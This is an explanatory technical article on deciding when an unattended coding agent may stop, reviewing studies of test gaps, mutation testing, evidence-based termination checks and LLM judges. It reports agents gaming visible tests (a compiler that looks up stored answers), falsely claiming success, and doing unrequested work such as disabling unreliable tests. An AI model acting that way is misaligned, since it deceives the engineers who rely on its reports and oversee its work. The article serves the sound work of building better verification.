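A script can meet all of these requirements and still accept bad work, because tests cover only some of what the engineer wants. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this gap can be by giving coding agents 30 systems-programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent saw a written specification and a set of tests that each exercised one feature. The researchers held back a second set that combined the same features. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test might need all three in one query.

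The held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification, according to Zhao and colleagues, and a reference program passes both sets. They define the gap as

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed).

Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored about 43–48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests, whichever of three search strategies the researchers ran it with. Large gaps were more common in large programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the reference program's length, although length explained only a modest part of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

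| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C "compiler" that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% |
| SQL database with a separate handler for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler written under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The lookup program contained a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs. The search strategy selected it over the genuine compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests. A stop rule that requires every test to pass would have rejected the lookup program at 97%, though the program might soon have reached 100%. The same rule would have ended the database run immediately and marked it complete.

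Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", a term that implies intent, but deliberate exploits were rare in their sample. The database agent had written each feature as a separate piece of code that could not pass information to the others, which is an ordinary design fault. The cause makes little difference for a stop rule, because the run ends early either way. The gap is also different from the false accept rate *a*, because it compares shares of tests, not shares of runs that a check wrongly ended.

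Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the human-supervised compiler, a 186,000-line program. It passes a standard suite of more than 900 C programs for validating compilers. Most of its failures on held-out tests came from compiling invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The standard suite did not test for this. Similarly, an authentication suite that tests only whether correct passwords work would pass a module that lets anybody in.

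More tests or more time did not reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. Longer searches did not remove the gap, and in several settings they widened it. In an earlier experiment on speeding up small GPU programs, the difference between apparent and real success grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest model tested still had one. The main study used models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.6, so current agents may do better.

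All of these programs started almost from nothing, unlike a migration in an existing code base. SWE-bench is closer to that case. It uses resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects and accepts a model's patch if it passes both the tests from the developers' own fix and the older regression tests. *UTBoost* (2025) generated additional tests and found 36 tasks whose original tests were insufficient. It then rechecked the patches that had passed those tasks and found errors in 170 of 599 (28.4%) in the Lite version of the benchmark and 92 of 584 (15.7%) in the Verified version. These rates apply only to tasks with known weak tests.

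*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests across SWE-bench Verified. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches (about one in five) failed the new tests. The accuracy of that count depends on the quality of the new tests.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes one such patch, for an issue with how the web framework Django escapes special characters. The developers' tests checked the escaped text but didn't cover the code further along that processes URLs, which also needed a change. The patch corrected the escaped text, so it passed, but it left the URL code unfixed. The migration could go wrong in the same way if login works but the code that renews a session still accepts only the old kind of token.

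### Measuring how much a check would miss

An engineer can use SpecBench's method of hiding some tests from the agent. For the migration, the visible tests might cover login, logout and password changes one at a time. A hidden test could change the password on one device and check that a second device is logged out. If the agent's work passes the visible tests but fails this one, the visible tests were too weak to end the run.

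Held-out tests lose their value once the agent learns from them. If a Stop hook returns a held-out test's error message as the reason to continue, the agent can write code for that particular test as if it could see it. The hook could refuse without giving details, but over a long run the agent would still learn something from repeated attempts. Running a few tests only in the morning, after an overnight run has ended, avoids the problem. They can't stop the agent from finishing too early that night, but they show how far to trust the visible tests on the next run.

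Mutation testing measures the tests without an agent. An engineer, or more often a tool, makes many copies of a working program and puts one small fault into each. In the authentication module, one copy might accept a token at the exact second it expires, and another might omit the check for locked accounts. The engineer then runs the suite on every faulty copy, or *mutant*. As *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines the terms, the tests kill a mutant if their output differs from the output on the original program, and otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is

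mutants killed / all mutants.

If a suite kills 41 of 50 mutants, its score is 82%. The nine survivors are more useful than the score, because each is a specific fault the check would accept. If the locked-account mutant survives, the engineer knows which test to write. A few survivors may be harmless, since some edits do not change what a program does. The survival rate of 18% resembles a false accept rate, but it is measured on small, artificial faults introduced one at a time, and an agent's mistakes may be larger and harder to catch.

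For this reason, SWE-ABS and *Probe to Generate* use more realistic faults. SWE-ABS generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. *Probe to Generate* makes a small edit to the correct patch that changes its behavior, and keeps the result only if all the original tests still pass. An engineer could do something similar before the migration by asking a model for ten convincing but broken versions of the current module. Tests that go through the public login page will work on both the old module and the new one.

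Many teams look instead at coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute, but a test can execute a line without checking what it does. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites earlier work by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found that coverage is not strongly correlated with a suite's effectiveness once the suite's size is taken into account. It also cites other work that did find a correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults. For test suites written by language models, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found only weak to negligible correlations between a suite's size and its mutation score. If an agent reports adding 200 passing tests to the migration, the engineer therefore has little reason to stop checking.

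### Rejecting correct work

A stricter test suite can also reject correct code, and the agent then keeps working after the task is done. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that SWE-ABS inspected all 500 tasks before its main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to the developers' particular fix. SWE-ABS revised or removed those tests, which would have counted some correct alternative patches as wrong.

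Developers' own tests often have the same defect. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems had flawed tests that reject working solutions. The sample probably overrepresents such tests, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and rejecting correct work is one cause of such failures. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. About 82 problems were flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 even if the other 362 have no flaws.

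In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details that the task never specified. One test file imported a function named get_annotation, which the task description didn't mention, so a working solution that used a different name failed before its behavior was tested. In another 18.8%, the tests required functionality that the task didn't describe. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one. These flaws remained after an earlier cleanup in which three experts reviewed every problem, partly to remove such tests and others that failed on the wrong operating system or Python version.

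OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, published in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks in the public set and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Only those received a full review. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

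Some tasks were broken in ways other than rejecting correct work, such as having misleading instructions. For 9.4% of the public set, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents found the same flaw in 4.1%.

Both benchmarks hide their tests from the model, which makes this kind of refusal more likely than in an ordinary overnight run. If a visible test imports get_annotation, the agent can read the test and use that name. The risk returns when an engineer holds tests back, so a hidden test of the migration should log in as a user would, not call a helper function whose name the agent has to guess. It also helps to run the finished check on code that should pass, preferably including a second correct version that somebody wrote differently, and on the unmigrated module. At least one part of the check should fail on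 the unmigrated module, because if the whole check passes before the agent has done anything, it can't show that the migration took place.

### Evidence-Carrying Termination

Test suites work for code, but many unattended tasks end in an answer, such as a total or a list, and nobody can write an ordinary test for an answer they don't know yet. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Jason Liu, 2026) proposes a deterministic check for these tasks, called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). The agent may end the run only if ordinary code can reconstruct its answer from recorded tool results.

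The code compares three records. The *contract* lists the answers that the task requires. For each answer it also fixes the permitted calculations, the entities and dates that the evidence must cover, how many pieces of evidence are needed, whether the answer may be empty and how much rounding is allowed. The agent does not write the contract during the run. The *evidence ledger* contains a receipt for each tool call, which records the tool, the value returned, where in the response the value appeared, whether the call succeeded and what the value describes. A piece of trusted software called an adapter creates these receipts. The *certificate* is what the agent submits when it wants to stop. It contains claims of the form

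(answer slot, value, receipts cited, calculation).

It also contains digests of the task description and the ledger. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text.

Suppose an agent has to report how many calls to the old login interface remain in version 41 of the code for a company's web and mobile services.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Contract | Slot: remaining calls. Evidence: one receipt for web and one for mobile, both from version 41. Calculation: sum. Tolerance: 0. |
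| Ledger | r1: web, version 41, 3 calls. r2: mobile, version 41, 2 calls. r3: mobile, version 38, 4 calls. All three searches succeeded. |
| Certificate | Task ID, task digest, ledger digest, and the claim (remaining calls, 5, [r1, r2], sum). |

The verifier works through the following steps and returns "complete" only if every one succeeds:

1. Compare the certificate's digest of the task description with the trusted digest.
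2. Compare the task ID and the ledger digest with those of the current run.
3. Reject conflicting receipt IDs, missing answers and extra answers that the contract forbids.
4. For each claim, confirm that every cited receipt exists and records a successful, validated call.
5. Confirm that the number of receipts and the entities and dates they cover match the contract.
6. Confirm that the contract permits the calculation with exactly these parameters.
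7. Repeat the calculation and compare the result with the claimed value.

In the example, the verifier adds 3 and 2, gets 5 and lets the agent stop. If the agent cites r3 instead of r2 and reports 7, the sum is right but step 5 fails, because r3 describes an old version. If it cites r1 and r2 but reports 6, step 7 fails. In both cases, and if it hits an internal error, the verifier returns "continue" with a code for the reason. A failed certificate does not prove that the task is impossible, so deciding when the agent is stuck requires a separate rule.

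A correct answer of 5 also means the migration is unfinished. ECT would still let the agent stop, because the task was to report a number and the number is right. To make the report a completion condition for the migration, the engineer would have to add a rule that the value must be zero.

Liu guarantees that "complete" means every required answer is present and follows from valid evidence, as long as the contract contains everything the task requires and the adapter records tool calls faithfully. A contract that omitted the mobile service would lead to a valid certificate for the web service alone. The digests reveal later changes to a record but can't show that the record was true when it was made.

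### How Evidence-Carrying Termination performed

Liu tested the verifier on 48 synthetic tasks, such as looking up a value, adding up figures or comparing two periods. He used 12 for development and held out 36. Each held-out task had one clean snapshot, where the agent should stop, and eight with a planted fault, where it should continue. The faults included a missing answer, evidence about the wrong date, a hidden tool error, a value altered after retrieval and a citation of a nonexistent receipt.

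| What decides whether to stop | Wrongly stopped (of 288 faulty snapshots) | Failed to stop (of 36 clean snapshots) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| Agent's check of its own work | 252 | 0 |
| Fixed heuristic | 252 | 0 |
| Critic core | 252 | 0 |
| LLM critic with the full trace | 56 | 18 |
| Reference rule with access to correct answers | 144 | 0 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 |

The critic core is the stopping component of an existing agent program whose source code Liu inspected. It can call a language model, but in this study its built-in shortcuts decided every case, so its 252 errors don't show how well language models judge. The critic with the full trace was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the whole record of the run. Its false accept rate was 19.4% and its false refusal rate was 50%. The reference rule, which no real harness could use, wrongly stopped half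 the time, presumably because an answer can be right while the evidence for it is defective.

The difference between 0 and 252 errors rests on less information than 288 cases suggest, because the critic core made seven errors out of eight on every one of the 36 tasks. Liu also built the faults to match the obligations that ECT checks, which he acknowledges favours ECT. The study mainly shows that the verifier works as designed.

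Removing ECT's checks one at a time shows which ones it needs. Without the requirement that every answer be present, ECT wrongly accepted all 36 snapshots with a missing answer. Without the recalculation, it accepted all 36 with an altered value. Without the scope check, it accepted 12 of the 36 with the wrong scope. Removing the check for failed tool calls or the check for nonexistent receipts made no difference, because the remaining checks caught those faults.

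In a second study, the agent could act on the verdict. Each of 24 new tasks had two versions, one in which the agent started with all the evidence it needed and one in which something was missing that it could still recover. Liu ran each version three times under each of four stopping rules, for a total of 576 runs, and allowed up to four decisions and three more tool calls per run. The main analysis excludes two tasks that he had reserved for evidence problems the verifier's guarantee doesn't cover.

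| Stopping rule | Stopped too early (of 66 incomplete starts) | Completed with support (of 132) | Failed to stop (of 66 clean starts) | Recovered missing evidence (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic core | 47 | 84 | 0 | 3 |
| Critic core with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 12 |
| LLM critic with the full trace | 18 | 64 | 21 | 19 |
| ECT | 0 | 97 | 0 | 18 |

The controller is the surrounding code from the same agent program, and it gives a stuck agent one chance to recover. Compared with it, ECT eliminated premature stops without reducing the number of supported completions. ECT's rate of supported completions was 3.8 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 9.1, so this is not good evidence of an improvement. In the other 35 of its 132 runs, ECT did not reach a supported completion within the budget, but it did not falsely label those tasks as complete.

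ECT used an average of 0.90 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.34 more seconds of model time per run than the controller, and cost about a quarter of a US cent more. These increases are small for an overnight job. They exclude the engineer's time to write the contract, which is likely to cost more.

This study included three types of fault that had not appeared before. ECT stopped too early in none of 18 such runs, compared with 6 for the controller. These are small numbers from synthetic tasks with one model setup, and nobody outside the project has yet reported reproducing either study. The verifier can recalculate results using only a fixed list of operations, such as sums, differences and rankings. It could confirm a count of remaining calls but not judge whether the new login code is well designed.

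### Gates and read-only auditors

Liu presents ECT as one of several systems that let an agent finish only on checked evidence. Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, starts by having a language model turn the goal into a sequence of stages, each with an executable test called a gate. The harness marks the run DONE only after every gate on the path has run and passed. Deng proves that DONE then implies the goal, provided that no gate passes wrongly, no other route leads to DONE, and the gates together cover the goal:

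(g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ) ⇒ G.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from these assumptions, and the weak one is coverage. In a preliminary trial, one goal asked for a file named hello.py, but the plan's gates were for hellopy.py. Another goal listed several kinds of dangerous file path to reject, but the plan had only a single check for an error. The agent satisfied both plans and delivered the wrong program. Deng therefore added an audit that compares the plan's text with the goal before work starts.

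In the main trial, with 1,050 runs per system, Goal-Autopilot reported a false success in 0.95% of runs. The rate was 8.10% for Reflexion, in which the agent criticizes and retries its own work, and 25.05% for StateFlow, which uses stages but can reach DONE without running a gate. But the plan audit also blocked 866 of Goal-Autopilot's runs before the agent took any action. In 750 runs on issues from SWE-bench Lite, each limited to ten minutes, Goal-Autopilot solved none and falsely reported success five times.

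Across all tasks, about 11% of Goal-Autopilot's reports of success were false, compared with just under half for the other two systems. Its reports were therefore more reliable, though it seldom reported success. Deng defends this trade-off by arguing that a stalled run is easier to recover from than a wrong patch that somebody has already merged. For the migration, this argument holds only if the harness lets the agent start on most nights.

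*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed gates with a model's review. A manager assigns one subtask at a time, an executor carries it out, and an auditor inspects the result with read-only tools. If the harness detects that the auditor has altered anything, the audit can't count toward completion. The manager never touches the files. It ends the run as DONE, BLOCKED or ASK based on the audited record, so the design covers escalation as well as completion.

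With Qwen 3.7-Plus as the model and Claude Code as the executor, the share of tasks solved rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, which mixes desktop and command-line work, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.7, it rose from 20.6% to 35.3% on 34 desktop tasks. On WeaveBench, the harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as the baseline, and the auditor accounted for 19% of the harness's total. On Terminal-Bench, the harness used 24% fewer tokens than the baseline, and the auditor accounted for 38%.

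These gains come from the whole arrangement, including the smaller subtasks and the fresh context for each one, so they don't show how much the audit itself contributed. The auditor can open files and run tests, but it is still a language model and can misread what it finds. Ma and colleagues report how many tasks succeeded but give no false accept or false refusal rate for the auditor.

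## Language models as judges of whether to stop

Suppose the engineer adds two conditions to the migration: the code must be clean, and the agent must change nothing that the migration doesn't require. A linter can check part of the first condition. No script can check the second, because a script can list the changed lines but can't determine which of them the migration needed. A language model can assess this by comparing the changed lines with the task. An LLM judge thus lets the stop rule include conditions that people can put into words but not into code. However, LLM judges make mistakes, at rates that vary widely between judges and between kinds of task.

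### How a judge produces a verdict

The harness first assembles a prompt containing the criterion, such as "every changed file is needed for the move to the new interface", and the evidence, which here is the original task and the diff (a list of all added and removed lines). The prompt also specifies an answer format that code can read, usually a small JSON object. In Advani's study of false success, the judges returned a true-or-false value for whether the agent had completed the task and a number for their confidence.

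Ordinary code then extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. A parser that looks for the word "met" anywhere in the reply will find it in "not met" and turn a refusal into an acceptance, so reading one named field with a fixed set of permitted values is safer. If the judge returns a confidence, the engineer chooses the threshold above which the harness accepts. A higher threshold lowers the false accept rate *a* and raises the false refusal rate *b*.

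Sometimes a model gives no usable answer. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, describes an earlier benchmark in which models with loosely worded prompts identified the right incident but left out the fields that the scoring program needed. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, planned to compare four judge models on coding work but had to drop one from the main analysis because its provider stopped returning verdicts.

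Before the run starts, the harness needs a rule for what to do when the judge returns no usable verdict. In a completion check, it should count a timeout or an unreadable reply as "not met", since a wrong refusal usually adds only one turn. After a few missing verdicts in a row, it should pause the run and label it "no verdict". Otherwise, an outage at the judge's provider will keep the agent working on finished code until the hard limit. In an escalation check, a missing verdict should block the action. The engineer should also log missing verdicts separately, because they would otherwise inflate the judge's measured refusal rate.

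### What the judge gets to see

*Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) points out that Claude Code's /goal evaluator uses only the conversation transcript to check the rules the user specified. Other judges also receive the final state of the work, and some can open files and run commands themselves.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested how much seeing the final state helps a judge. Six experts labeled 1,302 runs by browser agents as successes or failures. On a subset labeled by two annotators, the two agreed on success 89.3% of the time. A judge built on GPT-4o mini that saw only the agent's actions and reasoning accepted 73.9% of the successful runs, and 60.7% of its acceptances were right. When it also saw a text version of the last page, it accepted 86.1% of the successful runs, and 61.5% of its acceptances were right. With a screenshot instead of the text, 64.5%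 of its acceptances were right, and with both, 62.1% were. The final state therefore mostly helped the judge recognize success and did little to stop it from accepting failures.

A judge can also err by looking only at the final state. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six judge designs on 931 runs by phone agents. Two to four graduate students, from a group of nine, labeled each run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. A judge that saw only the last screen was right in 76–84% of cases, depending on the underlying model. A plain judge that saw 48 screenshots from across the run was right in 85–91%. The two designs also used different prompts, so the extra screenshots may not explain the whole difference. But one common error among the GPT-based judges was to rely on the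 last screen and miss that the agent had completed the task earlier.

A judge that sees only a code change may not know what the surrounding program does. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) studied how eight models judged single functions. It attributes 37% of their wrong acceptances to bugs they overlooked and another 32% to missing context, where the judge did not know that a correct solution had to use particular objects from elsewhere in the code.

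Access to the whole repository should help with missing context, but only if the judge uses it. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) gave a verifier the full repository and asked it to predict whether a patch would pass the tests without running them. Some of the verifier's errors came from assuming what a function did instead of tracing it. The verifier also had the correct patch and the tests, which no judge of an overnight migration would have.

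A judge that can run tools can check a claim, for instance by starting the application and logging in. Wang, Gu and colleagues recommend such judges for cases where a screen only looks right, though none of the six designs they tested could run tools. These judges cost more per check and can alter what they inspect, so they need read-only permissions.

### Error rates in browser, phone and computer use

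Most studies of judges report precision, the share of "met" verdicts that are right, and recall, the share of successful runs that the judge accepts. The false refusal rate follows directly, as b = 1 − recall. The false accept rate also depends on π, the share of runs that really succeeded:

a = π / (1 − π) × recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

None of the twelve judges that Lù and colleagues tested reached 70% precision, but those judges used models from early 2025. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 runs from the same collection, 32% of them successful. The table uses that 32% success rate to convert both sets of results, so the rates for the older judges are rough. The phone figures instead give the share of runs that at least four of five judge designs got wrong when built on the same model.

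| Judge | False accepts (a) | False refusals (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Browser: the benchmarks' own rule-based checks (Lù and colleagues) | about 5% | 44% |
| Browser: GPT-4o with the last page as text (Lù and colleagues) | about 17% | 17% |
| Browser: newer generative judges (*To Jev or Not to Jev*) | between 2% and 9% | 35–65% |
| Browser: Kev-4B, a small decision model (*To Jev or Not to Jev*) | about 22% | 12% |
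| Phone: GPT-5-mini, at least four of five designs wrong (Wang, Gu and colleagues) | 4% | 6% |
| Phone: Qwen2.5-VL-72B, at least four of five designs wrong (Wang, Gu and colleagues) | 16% | 1% |

The newer generative judges accepted unfinished tasks far less often than GPT-4o did, but they rejected between a third and two thirds of the finished ones. They saw no screenshots and at most 12,000 characters of the last page, which may explain some of the rejections. On phone tasks, changing only the model turned a strict judge into a lenient one. The judges built on Qwen mostly erred by accepting partly finished work or overlooking a constraint, such as "nearest" in a request for the nearest car park.

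*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published result for computer use. Its Universal Verifier, built on GPT-5.2, first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, scores the criteria against them, and checks for unrequested side effects before deciding whether the user would consider the task done. It wrongly accepted 1–8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager, both older judges.

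A strict judge can get a low false accept rate simply by refusing often, so a measure that counts both errors is more informative. Cohen's κ is such a measure. It compares observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The Universal Verifier reached a κ of about 0.7 with human labels during development, and Rosset and colleagues state that it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The older judges ran on older models (o4-mini and GPT-4o), so part of the improvement over them may come from the newer model rather than the verifier's design.

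A judge's published error rate may not hold on newer runs. WebVoyager compared its judge with human labels on 300 tasks and found agreement in 85.3% of cases, with a κ of 0.70. The Universal Verifier later reached about the same κ, but on the newer runs a version of WebVoyager's judge accepted nearly half or more of the failures.

### Judging code changes

For coding, the judges read patches by 35 agents for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified without running any code, and Li used the results of the benchmark's tests as the ground truth. For all three judges in the main analysis, error rates depended on which agent had written the patch, even after Li allowed for differences between the issues.

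The judges' false accept rate rose with the agent's capability, so a single rate would be misleading. Among patches for the same issue that failed the tests, the judges more often accepted those from stronger agents. Li found the same pattern with eight configurations of a second coding agent, OpenHands, on the same issues. A likely reason is that a strong agent's wrong patch looks more like a correct one. Flawed tests could also contribute, since they may reject some correct patches by strong agents. Li notes that an independent human review of the patches is still pending.

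A judge's error rates can go out of date when the agent changes, even if the judge stays the same. When Li tried to correct for judge error with rates measured on an agent's previous version, the average error in comparing the two versions grew from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

Advani tested a harder and more relevant case. A stop check mostly runs just after the agent claims to be finished, so it must tell true claims from false ones. Advani gave five judge models customer-service runs from τ²-bench and used the final database state as ground truth. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5. No combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification.

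Advani's judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) are no longer current, and a 2026 model may not do as badly. But the runs did contain usable signs of failure, since a simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. The classifier needs labeled examples from the same kind of work, and half of its flags were false alarms, so it can choose runs for a person to review but can't end a run itself.

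### Errors that worker and judge share

A separate judge helps most if it makes different mistakes from the agent it judges. Osmani describes an agent that is confident about a page's speed because it measured only the desktop version, although the user cares about phones. A second agent that runs its own measurement may catch this. A judge that reads only the first agent's transcript sees the same desktop figures and may make the same mistake.

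The agent's tone may also affect the judge. Advani's judges gave runs with confident closing language a completion score 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. With the closing message removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC rose from 0.576 to 0.640, though DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. Li then ran a randomised experiment in which only some judges saw the agent's final message, and found no increase in false acceptance among those that saw it. Hiding the message does no harm when the judge has a diff to read, but it probably won't help much.

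Evidence on judges from the same model family as the worker is mostly indirect. Li reviews earlier work that found language models tend to favor their own text, but it looked at written answers rather than agent runs.

Judges built on different model families can still make the same errors. In the phone study, at least four of the five GPT-based judges wrongly accepted 18 failed runs, and at least four of the five Qwen-based judges accepted 17 of the same 18. If the two models' errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about three. Wang, Gu and colleagues treat the shared cases as ambiguous, which seems plausible, but an engineer would most want a second opinion on ambiguous cases. Wrong refusals overlapped much less, with only 5 of the GPT-based judges' 30 shared by the Qwen-based judges. A second judge from another company would therefore have helped mainly by accepting finished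 work that the first had wrongly refused.

### Judge size, long runs and repeated calls

Claude Code uses a small, fast model for the /goal verdict by default, and the evidence doesn't show that this is generally a bad choice. Lù and colleagues found that GPT-4o had higher precision than GPT-4o mini when given the same evidence (69.8% against 61.5%). But on the part of the phone data that Wang, Gu and colleagues used for a training experiment, GPT-5-mini was right in 92.2% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 88.8%. Size mattered much more in the study of interruptions described below, in which the small model never signalled a stop.

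When a run is long, some of the record has to be left out of what the judge sees. At roughly equal cost, the GPT-5-mini phone judge was right in 91.2% of cases with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and in 86.6% with 192 blurry ones. Because the screenshots differed in both number and quality, this result doesn't show that length alone reduces accuracy. Rosset and colleagues argue that a judge with too many screenshots has to search for the few that matter, while one with only the last few can miss a decisive change earlier on. They therefore select evidence separately for each criterion. For the migration, the harness could give the judge the diff and the last test output instead of eight hours of conversation.

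The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same evidence. The Universal Verifier can run its last stages several times in parallel and take a majority vote on the outcome, which reduces errors that vary from call to call. Voting does not help when the model misreads a case every time, and the overlap between GPT-based and Qwen-based judges suggests that such cases are common among false accepts.

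### Spotify's judge

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a judge used in production. The company runs coding agents on thousands of software components without direct supervision. Before an agent can propose a change for merging, the harness runs deterministic checks for formatting, building and tests. With Claude Code, a Stop hook runs these checks. A language model then uses the diff and the original prompt to decide whether the change does what the prompt asked. Spotify added this judge because some agents did work that nobody had requested, such as restructuring code or disabling unreliable tests.

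Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter. The agent corrected its course after about half of those vetoes, so it failed to correct roughly one session in eight. The most common reason for a veto was work outside the prompt's instructions, which is almost the same as the migration's second extra condition.

Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge when it published these figures, so it is unknown how many of the vetoes were right. A successful correction doesn't prove that a veto was right, because an agent may remove a useful change to satisfy a mistaken judge. The figures also exclude bad changes that the judge let through.

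### Judging when to interrupt

For escalation, the judge has to recognise when a person should step in. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked whether people agree on when that is. Three trained annotators read the same 56-action run, in which a Claude agent fixed a bug in the astronomy library Astropy after a long struggle. They were given identical instructions and marked each action where the agent should pause, reflect or clarify something.

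The three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions as places to intervene. No action appears on all three lists, and only six appear on two. Their overall agreement was 0.047 by Krippendorff's α, which, like κ, is zero at chance and one for perfect agreement. The pair that agreed most had a κ of 0.349, and the pair that agreed least agreed less than chance would predict.

Modgil compared four kinds of detector against these labels. The first tracked the agent's simulated frustration level and fired when it passed a threshold. The second combined that level with patterns such as repeated failures, and the third searched the agent's reasoning for telling phrases. The fourth was an LLM judge given the annotators' instructions. The frustration detector's rules fired on 39–83% of actions across five runs, which makes them useless for picking a moment. Modgil first attributed this to agents never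 recovering from difficulty, but corrected the explanation in a second version, which said that the software could not register a recovery.

The judge's behavior depended heavily on which model was used and how much of the run it was shown. The table gives the share of the 56 actions at which each judge would have intervened, as a range across the three types of intervention.

| Judge model | With the last three thoughts | With the whole run so far |
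|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-5.4 | 0–3.6% | 14.3–32.1% |
| Claude | 12.5–23.2% | 7.1–32.1% |

In these results, the best F1 score for agreement with the main annotator was 0.22 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Values up to about 0.40 appear in the abstract. Neither figure means much, because a second annotator would have produced a different target. The scores were also unstable: in one setting, Claude called for reflection 6 times in a first sweep and 13 times in a repeat, and F1 fell from 0.545 to 0.222. Modgil calls the configurations identical, though the first sweep ran inside an existing session and the repeat used fresh, isolated agents.

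Modgil is clear that one run and three annotators can't establish how much people disagree in general. The question studied, when a struggling agent needs help, is also vague. The migration's escalation condition, to ask before touching the production database, is tied to a specific event, and two engineers would rarely disagree about whether it had occurred. "Stop and ask if you are stuck" needs to be tied to a specific event too. Osmani, for example, suggests stopping when the agent has given the same command a third time with no change in the result.

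Judges seem able to detect when an agent is looping. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, all judges did so with F1 scores of 84–90%. The generative judges scored only 27–34% on unintended side effects, and Kev-4B did not flag any at its standard threshold. A judge that reads the transcript is therefore a poor way to protect a production database from unintended changes.

### Rewriting "the code is clean"

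The engineer's other new condition is as vague as "stuck". One judge might accept the migrated module because the linter passes, while another might reject it because a function is long. The engineer can split the condition into yes-or-no criteria and require evidence for each answer.

| Criterion | Evidence the answer must cite | Best checked by |
|---|---|---|
| The linter reports no errors after the last edit | The command and its output | Script |
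| No changed file contains debug output or commented-out code | File and line of each instance, or the search that found none | Script, with a judge for doubtful cases |
| Nothing outside the authentication module calls the old interface | The search command and its result | Script |
| Every changed file is needed for the migration | For each file, the call or requirement that forced the change | Judge |
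| No new function repeats one that already existed | The names and locations of the functions compared | Judge |

A "cannot tell" answer counts as "no". Three of the five criteria need little or no judgment, so a script can check them, and that alone justifies the rewriting. For the other two, the script can at least confirm that the cited files and lines exist.

It is less clear whether such rewriting makes the judge itself more accurate. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the Universal Verifier's gain in agreement with people to better criteria, though they call that estimate anecdotal. They recommend criteria that don't overlap, so that a single mistake isn't counted several times, and that include nothing the task didn't ask for. They also advise against showing a model the agent's work before it writes the criteria, because the model will then tailor them to what the agent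 did.

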